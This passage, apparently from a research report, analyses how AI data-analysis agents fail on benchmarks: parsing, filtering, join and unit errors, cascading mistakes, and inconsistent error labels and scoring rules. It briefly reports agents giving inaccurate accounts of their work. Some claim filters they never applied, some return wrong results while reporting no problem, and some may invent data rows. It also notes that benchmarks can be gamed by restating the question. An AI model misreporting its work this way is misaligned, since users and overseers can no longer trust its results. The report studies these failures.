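The scoring probably explains a good part of it. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 16.3 in a simple harness, about the same as the best result two years later. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites a best score of 33.7 from another evaluation in 2025. Agents are unlikely to have become twice as good at this task in 2025 and then returned to their earlier level. The three evaluations used different harnesses, and the original judge was a version of GPT-4, while Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *GenoMAS* (2025) reports that another judge, Claude Sonnet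 4.5, gave the correct findings an average of only 85 out of 100 when it compared them with themselves.

The low context scores may also be due more to wording than to analysis. An agent could find the right relationship but describe the period or the group of people differently from the paper, and the judge might reject the context.

Other features of the benchmark make it easier to score points without a sound analysis. Many questions name the variables, and some give the direction of the relationship, so an agent can get a high score by repeating the question as a statement. This is probably part of why the models did so much better on variables than on context. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3 scored 11.5 without seeing the data and 12.1 when it wrote code to analyse it.

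## How do parsing, filtering and aggregation errors arise?

An agent that has chosen a valid method can still report a wrong number if its code reads, selects or combines the data incorrectly. In a *parsing error*, the code misreads a value or file, for example by swapping the day and month in a date. In a *filtering error*, it keeps or drops the wrong rows. In an *aggregation error*, it combines the data incorrectly, for example by taking a simple average of figures that need different weights.

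The program usually runs to the end despite such a mistake. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 580 runs of the agent DS-STAR, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that scored zero on KramaBench and two other benchmarks. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem.

### Three wrong answers from one table

The invented county file of first vaccinations can produce several such results. The county vaccinated 4,200 people in April 2025. The original file has separate columns for women, men and the total, but many publishers use a longer layout with one row for each count, and an agent may convert a file to that layout itself. The April rows then look like this:

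| date | district | sex | people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/04/2025 | North | female | "1,300" |
| 03/04/2025 | North | male | 950 |
| 03/04/2025 | North | total | "2,250" |
| 03/04/2025 | South | female | 900 |
| 03/04/2025 | South | male | "1,050" |
| 03/04/2025 | South | total | "1,950" |

This code converts the file and gets the right answer:

```python
df = pd.read_csv("first_vaccinations.csv", dtype=str)
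df = df.melt(id_vars=["date", "district"], var_name="sex", value_name="people")
df["date"] = pd.to_datetime(df["date"], format="%d/%m/%Y")
df["people"] = df["people"].str.replace(",", "").astype(int)
df = df[df["sex"] == "total"]
april = df[(df["date"] >= "2025-04-01") & (df["date"] < "2025-05-01")]
print(april["people"].sum())
```

Two steps are new: line 2 changes the layout, and line 5 keeps only the rows marked "total". Small changes to lines 3, 4 and 5 give wrong answers without any error message:

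| Mistake | Change to the code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds every April row, including the totals | Line 5 missing | 8,400 |
| Reads dates month first | Line 3 uses `pd.to_datetime(df["date"])` | 2,800 |
| Turns numbers with commas into missing values, then adds every April row | Line 4 uses `pd.to_numeric(df["people"], errors="coerce")`, and line 5 missing | 1,850 |

Without line 5, the code adds 2,200 women, 2,000 men and the 4,200 people in the total rows, so it counts everyone twice.

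Without a stated format, pandas reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March and 04/03/2025 as 3 April. The April filter therefore drops the real April rows and keeps the March ones, whose totals are 1,500 and 1,300. If 25/04/2025 appeared further down a longer file, recent versions of pandas would stop with an error because there is no 25th month. An agent might respond to the error by adding `errors="coerce"`, which turns any date that doesn't fit into a missing value. The code would then run, lose every date after the 12th of the month, and still swap the day and month in the others.

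The same option causes the comma error. `pd.to_numeric` can't read "1,300" as a number, so it substitutes a missing value, which the sum skips. Only the 950 men in North and the 900 women in South are counted, giving 1,850. An agent that sensibly left out the total rows would also get 1,850. An agent that kept only the total rows would get zero, because every total contains a comma, and would probably notice that something was wrong.

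An agent can also fail to convert the text to numbers at all. Adding two pieces of text joins them, so the April totals would become "2,2501,950", which is obviously wrong. An error in finding the largest value is harder to notice. Python compares text one character at a time, and 9 comes after 1 and 2, so the largest count in the file would appear to be 950 instead of 2,250.

Hasegawa and colleagues found parsing, filtering and aggregation errors when they examined Gemini 2.5 Flash's wrong answers on DataGovBench. In tables with rows for "male", "female" and "total", the model often failed to filter out the overlapping rows. It also misread day-first dates in pandas and left numbers such as "1,234,567" as text.

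The summary that Gemini received may partly explain the difference between these mistakes. It listed every category in text columns with up to 20 categories, so it probably included the word "total" for many of these tables, and the model failed to act on it. For date columns, the summary gave only the earliest and latest values, which may not show whether the day or the month comes first.

### Patterns that match the wrong text

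When a value is inside a sentence, an agent usually looks for it with a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes the text to find. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that searched for MALE to identify men in the Data Agent Benchmark's cancer records. The search also matched women, because FEMALE contains MALE.

The county table has a separate column for sex, but an agent could make the same mistake there by writing `df["sex"].str.contains("male")` instead of `df["sex"] == "male"`. If asked how many men the county vaccinated in April, it would report 4,200 instead of 2,000.

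In another case, the agent had to find which decade's books had the highest ratings. The publication year was in a free-text description, so the agent searched for any four digits beginning with 19 or 20 and took the smallest match. For a book from 2004, it found 1932 inside the ISBN, the book's identification number, and placed the book in the 1930s.

A pattern can also miss values it should match. The benchmark's patent records contain dates such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the agents wrote patterns that covered every form. Any date the pattern misses is left out of the analysis. This seems to be a major reason all three agents failed every patent question in the main test.

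Ma and colleagues deliberately hid many of these values in sentences, so the failures are weak evidence of how agents would handle a portal file with a clean date column. They are more relevant to data that includes free text, such as police or inspection reports. In Indiana's arrest data, for example, offences are categorised by keywords in their descriptions, and about 7% of offences have no category yet. An agent that added up only the named categories would leave those offences out.

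### Filters that select the wrong rows

A filter can fail because it uses the wrong column. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick had to count orders above a given amount, such as 24734. In two of 30 runs, it compared the amount with the order ID instead of the order amount. The columns had similar names, ORD_ID and ORD_AMT, and a bare 24734 looks like an order number. In some of the successful runs, the model first listed the values in the columns it planned to filter on.

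Listing the values also helps when the filter uses the right column but the wrong name for a value. Yan and colleagues describe a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". A filter for "United States" would return no rows, which an agent might notice. A filter that accepts either "United States" or "Canada" would return only the Canadian rows, and the result could look normal.

Agents sometimes mistake an empty result for a finding. *DataSage* (2025) describes a case in which AgentPoirot had to assess whether a summer marketing campaign had raised sales. One table stored its dates as text and the other as proper dates, so no dates matched and the combined table was empty. The agent concluded that the campaign had no impact.

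An agent may also add a restriction that the user didn't request. For one Data Agent Benchmark question, the agent had to find every children's book with an average rating of at least 4.5 since 2020. It fetched only 200 reviews and 500 books because it used LIMIT, which caps the number of rows a database returns. Such a cap is useful for a first look at a large table, but the agent left it in the code that produced the answer. In another run, the agent omitted the user's condition that a book's average rating must be exactly 5.0.

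The information needed to select the right data may appear only in the metadata. Hasegawa and colleagues describe datasets with a separate table for each year, where the description gives the year but the table doesn't. If Gemini overlooked the description, it could answer a question about one year from another year's table. The code would look correct because it would contain no year to check.

An agent's explanation may not reveal a faulty filter either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may say it excluded trial accounts when its query included them.

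### Mistakes in the calculation

An agent can select the right rows and still combine them wrongly. Suppose one book has a single 5-star review and another has nine reviews that average 3 stars. The average of the two books' averages is (5 + 3) / 2 = 4.0. But the ten reviews total 5 + 27 = 32 stars, so the average over all reviews is 3.2. On the question about decades, an agent averaged the books' averages when the benchmark required an average over all reviews.

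That question is somewhat ambiguous, since "highest average rating" could mean either calculation. With official rates, the correct choice is usually clearer. If unemployment is 10% in a district with 1,000 workers and 4% in a district with 9,000, the average of the two rates is 7%. But 460 of the 10,000 workers are unemployed, so the overall rate is 4.6%.

#### Joining tables

Many questions need data from more than one table. Code usually combines tables with a *join*, which pairs rows that share a value, such as the name of a district. If a row in one table matches several in the other, the join repeats it. Suppose an agent joins the county's April totals to a list that has two clinics in North and one in South. North's 2,250 appears twice, and the sum is 6,450 instead of 4,200.

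Yan and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, which should give five rows. It joined the rankings without specifying how to match their rows, so the code paired every row in one with every row in the other. The resulting table was well formed but had 25 rows, most of them meaningless pairs.

An *inner join* can also lose data, because it drops any row that has no match in the other table. If the list of clinics called the North district "Northern", the join would drop that district and leave only South's 1,950 people. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, the agent lost a year from its results this way.

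#### Positions and units

Figures downloaded directly from a statistical office can also be misread. Eurostat sends its figures as one long list, with separate lists of the countries, years and other categories, and the program has to calculate which position belongs to which combination. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* points out that a program that gets this calculation wrong may still return a number.

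A list might give 2023 and 2024 data for countries A, B and C, with both years for A first, then both for B and both for C. The 2023 figure for B is then in third place. A program that expects all three countries for 2023, followed by all three for 2024, would look for it in second place and return A's figure for 2024, which is a real statistic but for the wrong country and year.

The agent must also get the unit right. If unemployment rises from 5% to 6%, the increase is 1 percentage point, or 20 percent. Eurostat publishes GDP in millions of euros, so a program that reported a figure of 350,000 as plain euros would understate GDP by a factor of a million.

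In 180 runs of the September 2026 Eurostat tests, Claude Sonnet 5 had a description of each dataset and up to three attempts. The benchmark classed the error as a wrong unit in 13 of those runs. Some of these answers may have had the right number with the wrong label, which still misleads a reader who takes percentage points for percent.

### What a plausibility check misses

An *implausible aggregate* is a total, mean or rate that contradicts known facts about the world or the data. The county has 7,500 people, so it can't have given 8,400 people a first vaccination. An agent that compared its answer with the population would catch this mistake, but it would miss the other two wrong answers from the table, 2,800 and 1,850.

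The population check would also pass the 6,450 from the faulty join. It could even miss the double counting if the agent also read the dates month first, because the women, men and totals in the March rows add up to 5,600. Totals often have a known maximum but rarely a known minimum, so a population check is better at catching repeated rows than missing ones.

Comparing figures within the file catches more errors. The counts of women and men should add up to the total, but after the comma error the total rows sum to zero while the others sum to 1,850. This check also misses the date error, because the March rows contain 1,300 women and 1,500 men, which add up to the total of 2,800. The file's dates are valid whether the day or the month is read first, so to catch the error the agent has to read the data dictionary or compare its answer with another source.

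Harnesses often check for obvious failures, such as a crash, a missing value or an empty chart. A plausible but wrong number passes these checks. In the best of the four Eurostat test conditions, about one in five programs that ran and returned output in the required form still gave an answer with an error, such as the wrong rows or unit.

An agent can also make errors by doubting a correct result. In the Data Agent Benchmark, one agent had correctly answered a question about sales records, then read a hint that identifiers in the dataset were damaged. The damage didn't affect that question, but the agent assumed its answer was wrong and replaced it with an incorrect one. Empty or surprising results may also be correct, so an agent has to find out why a result looks odd before rejecting it.

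### How an early mistake spreads

Users often ask several questions in a row, and the agent reuses its earlier results. If it has wrongly reported 2,800 vaccinations for April and the user asks what share of the county that is, it will answer 37% instead of 56% even if it divides correctly. In DataGovBench's linked questions, Hasegawa and colleagues found that Gemini's code for the later question was usually correct but used a wrong answer from an earlier one.

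In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations. Their benchmark, LongDS, appeared in May 2026 and has 68 tasks based on public Kaggle notebooks. Each task is a conversation of about 33 turns, and there are 2,225 turns in total. Every turn is a new request with its own correct answer, and the agent's variables stay in memory throughout the task. On average, the oldest result a turn depends on is from about 11 turns earlier.

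In one 36-turn task about Netflix, the agent first builds tables that it will need later. At turn 18, the user changes the cutoff for a long film, but only for that question. At turn 24, the user asks about the current top markets using scores from turn 12, before a later adjustment. The agent has to remember which definitions still apply and which version of each result to use.

| Model | All turns | Sets up a new definition or result | Changes a definition permanently | Changes it for one question | Returns to an earlier version |
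|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 52.4% | 41.1% | 36.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 46.8% | 35.0% | 28.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.6% | 44.2% | 31.0% | 31.5% | 21.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.7% | 43.0% | 30.1% | 26.4% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0% | 35.7% | 23.9% | 19.2% | 16.8% |

Accuracy was almost 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Small error rates can compound over many steps into a large drop. When an answer depends on 11 earlier steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all 11 right only about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹), if its errors are independent.

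Later requests also tend to be harder, so spreading errors can't explain the whole drop. A later request can depend on more earlier results, and accuracy fell as the number of those results grew. To separate the causes, Xu and colleagues had a coding agent label 3,207 wrong turns. Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of failures came from mishandling the conversation's history rather than from ordinary mistakes in coding or statistics. The most common history failures were *cascade errors*, in which the agent does the current step correctly but starts from an earlier wrong result.

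A single mistake can therefore make many later answers wrong. Gemini, which scored 48.5%, gave the user wrong answers in more than half of its turns, but some of these may have come from earlier mistakes rather than new ones.

The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per turn late in a task than early in it. Some of this reduction is efficient, since an agent doesn't need to load the same file twice. But Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents also checked their work less, which would make early mistakes harder to find.

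Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's variables once during each task to see whether this would improve accuracy. They kept the conversation intact, but the model had to rebuild whatever variables it needed. On the remaining turns, accuracy rose slightly in tasks where an uninterrupted run had scored below 70%, and fell substantially in tasks where it had scored higher. They conclude that clearing the variables can remove errors but also destroys correct work.

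Chance could produce part of this pattern. Even if clearing the variables has no effect, an agent that scored unusually badly or well on a task partly through luck will tend to score closer to its average on a second attempt. A second uninterrupted run of each task would show how much of the change was due to chance.

The harness and settings also affect how well an agent performs in a long conversation. On a sample of 12 LongDS tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% in Codex at a high reasoning setting, compared with 57.0% in the basic harness. All five models in the main test are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

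## Which errors are most common, and do evaluations agree?

Several research groups have counted agents' mistakes by type, and the most common error differs between benchmarks. It was missed filter conditions on DataGovBench and faulty implementation on the Data Agent Benchmark. On DataSpace, a newer benchmark, the most common error was working out the right result but writing it in the wrong form.

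*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 410 questions about finance, the economy and healthcare. Each question comes with a folder of about 20 files, which may include tables, databases, long PDF reports and videos, in Chinese, English or both. The agent must return a complete table, and one extra or missing column makes the whole answer wrong. The best of six models, Grok 4.5 (released by xAI in July 2026), answered 66.3% correctly. Li and colleagues then looked for the cause of 136 of Grok 4.5's 138 failures.

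| Benchmark | Model | Failures examined | Who labelled them | Leading categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataGovBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 207 | The researchers | Missed filter condition 32.4%, conversion or parsing 23.2%, reuse of an earlier wrong answer 8.7%, wrong table 4.3% |
| Data Agent Benchmark | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 196 | GPT-5 | Faulty implementation 57%, wrong plan 31%, wrong data 11% |
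| CoDA-Bench | GPT-5.5 | Probably 200 | The researchers | Code 44.0%, finding data 33.0% |
| CoDA-Bench | Kimi-K2.6 | Unclear | The researchers | Finding data 40.7%, code 34.7% |
| DataSpace | Grok 4.5 | 136 | GPT-5.6 Sol, checked by a person | Form of the final answer 52.2%, misunderstood question 22.8% |

Two of the totals are estimates. The DataGovBench percentages all correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 207. Gemini got about 206 of the 414 individual questions wrong, so Hasegawa and colleagues probably labelled every wrong answer. For CoDA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues sampled 200 failures at random. GPT-5.5's percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 200, but Kimi's do not.

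### What counts as a failure

In 71 of the 136 DataSpace failures, Grok already had the right result, or all the values it needed, and made its mistake while writing the final table. In 60 of these, it added or left out columns. In another nine, it changed the rounding or format of the values.

In one DataSpace task, for example, the agent must find frozen shareholdings of at least 5% in a company and list the shareholder, the number of shares and two dates. It needs the percentages to choose the rows, but the question doesn't ask for them, so an agent that kept them in its table would fail.

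The Data Agent Benchmark accepts a reply that contains the right answer along with other material, so an extra column would not make an answer wrong there. DataSpace's largest error category therefore results partly from its scoring rule. If all 71 answers had counted as correct, Grok's score would have been 84% instead of 66%. A rule that allowed extra columns would raise the score by less, because some of the tables lacked a column the user had requested.

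The DataSpace results look quite different without those 71 failures. Grok misunderstood the question in 31 of the remaining 65, for example by applying the wrong condition or returning one row per company instead of one per transaction. In another 12, it read the right values but misinterpreted them, for example by assigning the wrong unit. In nine, it missed records or misread a file. Only five were calculation errors, which include mistakes in filtering and joining.

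Other models may fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, scored 49.3% on questions that required several columns but only 15.2% on those that required one, while Grok scored about the same on both. Claude may often add supporting columns to simple answers, which would explain the gap, but this is a guess because Li and colleagues examined only Grok's failures.

### Whether the agent has to find the data

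The share of failures caused by using the wrong data is much larger when the agent has to do more searching. In DataGovBench, the agent receives the right dataset, so the only possible data error is choosing the wrong table within it, and this accounts for 4.3% of errors. In the Data Agent Benchmark, the agent receives the right databases but must choose the tables and columns, and the share is 11%. In CoDA-Bench, the agent searches an average of 980 files, and the share is 33% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Kimi.

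DataSpace is a partial exception. Its agents also have to pick out the relevant files, but Grok chose the wrong source in only three of the 136 failures. A folder of 20 files is much easier to search than a collection of 980, and Grok may also be better at finding the right files than the models in the CoDA-Bench analysis.

Zhang and colleagues describe a typical search failure. The agent had to count the Kaggle competitions between May 2021 and June 2023 that mentioned generative AI. It chose a dataset with a promising name and printed the latest date in it, September 2022, but carried on. It found two competitions instead of ten. The counting code was sound, so someone who checked only that code would have missed the mistake.

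Zhang and colleagues tested how much searching matters, without relying on labelled failures, by giving GPT-5.5 the locations of the right files. Its failure rate on the hard subset fell from 55.5% to 31.1%, a 44% reduction. In their labelled sample, they attributed 33% of failures to finding data. The two figures are reasonably consistent, because every task in the hard subset needs at least two files, so searching should matter more there.

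### One mistake under four schemes

The categories also have different boundaries. Suppose an agent reports that the county vaccinated 8,400 people in April instead of 4,200, because it added the "total" rows to the rows for women and men. Each benchmark has its own definitions, and under these the same mistake could receive any of seven labels:

| Benchmark | Label | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
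| DataGovBench | Missed filter condition | Always |
| Data Agent Benchmark | Wrong plan | The agent never intended to exclude the total rows |
| | Faulty implementation | It intended to, but its filter didn't work |
| CoDA-Bench | Task understanding | It misread what the rows meant |
| | Code | It understood the rows but wrote the wrong analysis |
| DataSpace | Misinterpreted data | It took "total" to be a separate group of people |
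| | Computation | It knew what "total" meant but left out the filter |

The DataGovBench label is the only one a labeller can read directly from the code. Hasegawa and colleagues give double counting of this sort as their main example of a missed filter condition. For the other three benchmarks, the labeller must work out what the agent understood or intended, and the record of its steps may not make this clear.

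Categories with similar names can also cover different mistakes. In CoDA-Bench, "code" means incorrect analysis logic, which includes much of what Ma and colleagues call a wrong plan in the Data Agent Benchmark. Their "faulty implementation" includes badly parsed text, which Hasegawa and colleagues count under conversion. The 44% for code in CoDA-Bench and the 57% for implementation in the Data Agent Benchmark therefore measure different things.

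### Several mistakes in one answer

A wrong answer can result from more than one mistake. If the agent in the county example also read the dates month first, it would report 5,600. Correcting only the dates would give 8,400, and correcting only the double counting would give 2,800, both of which are still wrong.

Li and colleagues gave each DataSpace failure one label, for the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected and that determined the result. In the county example, this would be the misread dates, because the code converts the dates before it filters the rows. The double counting would not appear in the error totals. Ma and colleagues told GPT-5 to choose one category by default, and to add another only if no single category could explain the failure.

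Labelling each failure by its earliest mistake shifts the totals towards the early stages of the work. Even so, over half of Grok's failures began at the last stage, when it wrote out the answer.

The DataSpace results also show why the cause of a failure can't be identified from the final output alone. Of the 74 answers with the wrong number of columns, 58 went wrong when Grok wrote the final table, but the other 16 went wrong earlier, for example because Grok misunderstood the question. In another 13 failures, Grok submitted no answer. In five of these, it simply ran out of steps or stopped too soon. In the other eight, an earlier mistake had already misdirected its analysis, so a larger step limit might not have helped.

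### Scores for separate skills

Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in individual skills with *AgenticDataBench*, a benchmark of 344 tasks from 15 fields, including 102 from the Chinese fintech company Ant Group. Experts listed the skills each task requires, such as handling missing values, with an average of 23.5 per task. A language model then compared the agent's work with the correct solution and scored the agent's use of each skill.

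Across all agents, the lowest-scoring skills were aligning and merging data, making histograms, and cleaning text. Agents also struggled with merging and text cleaning in the Data Agent Benchmark, where Ma and colleagues had deliberately made both difficult. Agents did better at handling file formats and at general programming.

These scores do not show how many failures each weakness caused, because an agent might be bad at histograms but seldom need one. Sun and colleagues take the broad agreement between skill scores and task accuracy as support for their method. But the model's skill scores were meant to be consistent with the score for the whole task, so the scoring method itself produces some of that agreement.

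The harness can also cause a low skill score. One of the four harnesses, DA-Agent, stopped any step that ran for more than a minute. This sometimes cut off the training of a predictive model on a large table, so the agent had to use a simpler model. Every language model that Sun and colleagues ran in DA-Agent scored relatively low on training models, and a longer time limit might well have raised these scores.

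Their data also shows that errors during a run don't reliably predict the final result. Kimi-K2.5 in Codex had the highest overall score of the 12 combinations of model and harness, at 48.8%, but only 59.5% of its steps ran successfully, the lowest share of any combination. It tried many approaches and used the error messages to improve its code.

### How reliable the labels are

Ma and colleagues tested their labels more thoroughly than most. Two of them read 30 failed runs on the book-review data and defined the categories from those. GPT-5 then labelled 196 failed runs, one for each question that an agent got wrong at least once. The researchers gave it the question, the correct answer and the full record of the run, and told it to ignore steps that did not contribute to the final answer.

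One of the researchers then labelled 30 of the 196 runs. These labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 20 runs. In three others, the researcher agreed with GPT-5 but added a category, and in the remaining seven the researcher disagreed. Because the sample was only 30 runs, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be between about 50% and 80%.

Ma and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, label all the runs again:

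| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% |

They measured the agreement between the two models with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the three main categories, kappa between the two models was 0.42 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. If one model finds faulty implementation in 57% of runs and the other in 44%, they would agree by chance on about 49% of runs (0.57 × 0.44 + 0.43 × 0.56). A kappa of 0.44 then corresponds to agreement on about 72%, so in more than a quarter of runs the two models disagreed about whether the implementation was at fault.

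Ma and colleagues point out that the error categories rank in the same order of frequency for both models. But with GPT-5.4, faulty implementation is ahead of a wrong plan by only two percentage points, or about four runs. The labels are therefore weak evidence that faulty implementation is the more common of the two, though they are good evidence that agents on this benchmark seldom fail by choosing the wrong data.

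The instructions to the labelling models may explain some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues call it a wrong plan when an agent averages the books' average ratings instead of averaging all the reviews. But their labelling prompt lists a very similar mistake, dividing by the number of distinct items instead of the number of records, under faulty implementation, so a careful labeller could reasonably choose either category.

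The choice of runs also affects the shares. Each agent tried each question five times, but Ma and colleagues labelled only one failed run per question. A question that an agent failed once therefore counts as much as one it failed five times, so the shares could differ from a user's chance of meeting each type of error.

For each failure on DataSpace, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cause, cited the step where the failure began and suggested a correction. A researcher then checked the evidence and confirmed or changed the label. This is stricter than using a model alone, but a reviewer who has seen a plausible explanation may be inclined to accept it. Having a second person label the failures without seeing the proposals would be a better test of the labels.

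#### Invented data

An agent that cannot open a file may make up a few rows so that its code will run, then report a result from them. This is one of the worst failures for a user, because the result has no connection to the real data. None of the most common error categories in these analyses is specific to invented data. A labeller could put such a case under wrong data, faulty implementation or misunderstanding, so we cannot tell from the published shares how often it happens.

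Two studies provide some evidence of related behaviour. Hasegawa and colleagues found that models tended to rely on guessed values when they saw only the first ten rows of each table. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered more than half of the questions without opening any data. Both results show models filling gaps in what they had read, but neither shows that they made up whole datasets.

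### Patterns that appear in several evaluations

Most failed runs still produce an answer. Crashes and timeouts were rare in the Data Agent Benchmark's 1,560 runs, and execution errors caused 6.5% of GPT-5.5's failures on CoDA-Bench. Grok gave no answer in about a tenth of its DataSpace failures. The main exceptions occur when a model works poorly with its harness. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only 88% of the AgenticDataBench tasks in Codex because it often stopped early, but it finished nearly all of them in Claude Code.

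Simple arithmetic also seems to cause few failures. The agent usually goes wrong when deciding what the question means, which rows belong in the answer, or how to turn text into usable values. Once it has written the right formula, Python does the calculation. This fits what Miao and colleagues found for statistical tests.

Agents also seem to include the right steps but apply them to the wrong data or carry them out badly. KramaBench has a separate score for how many of the required steps an agent's code includes. To test OGDA, a harness that makes the agent read a description of each file's contents before using the file, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in it and in other harnesses. The agent included more of the required steps in DatawiseAgent than in smolagents (52.9% against 43.1%), but its answers scored about the same (56.8% against 56.4%). In OGDA, it scored slightly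 lower for steps than in DatawiseAgent (49.8%) but much higher for answers (73.0%). The comparison is only suggestive, because the harnesses differ in many ways and an agent may reach the right answer through steps other than those the benchmark lists.

#### Do stronger models fail at later stages?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from CoDA-Bench that weaker models fail more often at finding data, while stronger models' errors shift towards analysis and code. Each error type's share of a model's failures doesn't show whether stronger models make more coding errors or just fewer errors of other kinds. Multiplying each share by the model's overall failure rate gives a better comparison. In the harness they used for this analysis, GPT-5.5 failed 40.3% of the tasks and Kimi-K2.6 failed 56.2%.

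| Cause | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 | Share of failures, Kimi-K2.6 | Share of all tasks, GPT-5.5 | Share of all tasks, Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 33.0% | 40.7% | 13% | 23% |
| Understanding the task | 16.5% | 12.0% | 7% | 7% |
| Code | 44.0% | 34.7% | 18% | 20% |
| Execution | 6.5% | 12.6% | 3% | 7% |

GPT-5.5 made coding errors on about as many tasks as Kimi did. They were its largest error category mainly because it was better at finding data and crashed less often. An agency that switched from Kimi to GPT-5.5 should expect fewer wrong files, but it would have to check the analysis code just as carefully.

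The difference in the shares could be partly due to chance. Even if Zhang and colleagues labelled 200 failures for each model, a gap as large as the one between 33.0% and 40.7% would arise by chance about one time in ten. The results across all 1,009 tasks are stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at finding data. It used exactly the right files in 82.1% of them, compared with 71.5% for Kimi.

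Similarly, on LakeQA, GPT-5.2 usually failed at an earlier stage than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored higher. These are only two pairs of models, and both benchmarks require a difficult search. When the agent receives the right file at the start, there are no search failures to avoid, so a stronger model can do better only by making fewer mistakes in understanding the question, analysing the data and writing up the answer.

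## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

Whether an answer counts as an error depends partly on the scoring rule. Suppose four agents reply to the question of how many people the county vaccinated in April 2025, and the answer key contains 4200. Their replies are "4200", "4,150", "about 4,200 people" and "4,200, or possibly 8,400". Five kinds of scoring rule are common, and they agree only about "4200":

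| Rule | "4200" | "4,150" | "about 4,200 people" | "4,200, or possibly 8,400" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Match after removing commas and words | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Number within 5% | Right | Right | Invalid | Invalid |
| Right answer somewhere in the reply | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Language model as judge | Right | Probably wrong | Probably right | Depends on its instructions |

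The 5% row follows LongDA, which accepts only a number with no words as an answer. The row below it requires the exact number to appear in the reply, although a benchmark can combine this rule with a tolerance.

### Exact and normalised matches

DataGovBench uses exact match for text answers. This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but an agent can fail because of how it writes a correct answer. To limit this, Hasegawa and colleagues state the required form, such as a list of pairs, in each question. An agent could still be marked wrong for reporting a rate as 23.67 when the answer key has 23.7.

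The exact-match rule also influenced which questions are in the benchmark. Hasegawa and colleagues dropped a question as too easy if four models gave exactly the same answer. If three models had answered "4200" and the other "4,200", the question would have stayed in. The benchmark therefore probably includes some easy questions, which would raise the scores a little.

Many scorers first *normalise* the reply and the answer key, converting both to a common form. Ignoring capitals and extra spaces is harmless for most answers, and removing commas turns "4,200" into 4200. Removing words as well makes "about 4,200 people" match, but the scorer could then read "3 million" as 3. Number formats also differ between countries, so a scorer might read "4.200", the German way of writing 4,200, as 4.2.

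### Numerical tolerance

A *tolerance* is how far a number may lie from the ground truth and still count as correct. In LongDA, Li and colleagues accept an answer if its distance from the published figure is no more than

max(0.05 × |truth|, 1)

With a 5% tolerance and a correct answer of 4,200, any answer from 3,990 to 4,410 counts as correct. The three wrong answers from the county table (8,400, 2,800 and 1,850) would all fail, but an agent whose faulty filter dropped 200 people would still pass.

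Some allowance is reasonable, because agencies round their published figures and a public file can differ slightly from the one the agency used. The 1 in the formula is a minimum allowance, which Li and colleagues added so that the rule would not be too harsh on small numbers, but it makes the rule very lenient for them. If the true prevalence of a disease is 3.0%, 5% of that is 0.15 percentage points, but the minimum allows a full point, so an answer of 3.9% passes although it is 30% too high. If the true prevalence is 1.0%, an answer of zero passes.

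The minimum allowance of 1 applies whenever the true value is below 20, since 5% of 20 is 1. Many health statistics are below 20, including the rates of severe obesity and chronic lung disease in LongDA's questions. Agents must give answers to one decimal place, so rounding could justify an allowance of about 0.1 but not 1.

The allowance also depends on the unit. One LongDA question asks for the total revenue of US state governments in trillions of dollars. If the answer were 3, the rule would accept anything from $2 trillion to $4 trillion. If the question asked for the same figure in billions, the answer would be 3,000 and the allowance would be only $150 billion.

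Passing this rule is also only weak evidence that an agent weighted the data correctly. If the correct obesity rate is 40%, the rule accepts answers from 38% to 42%. An agent that used the wrong survey weight, or none, would often get an answer in that range if obesity did not vary much between the groups that the survey sampled at different rates.

Li and colleagues tested other tolerances and found that looser ones raised match rates but left the models' ranking and the gaps between them about the same. They conclude that the evaluation is not overly sensitive to the choice of tolerance. This supports using LongDA to compare models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's 69% is a good estimate of its accuracy. They also seem to have varied only the percentage and not the minimum. If so, tolerances of 1%, 5% and 30% would give the same result for a true figure of 3.0, because the minimum of 1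 is larger than all three allowances.

### A right answer anywhere in the reply

For each question in the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues wrote a short program that checks whether the agent's reply contains the correct answer. If the answer is a number, the reply must contain a value within a set tolerance of it. If the answer is a list, every item must appear. If it consists of pairs, such as book titles and their ratings, each rating must appear near its title.

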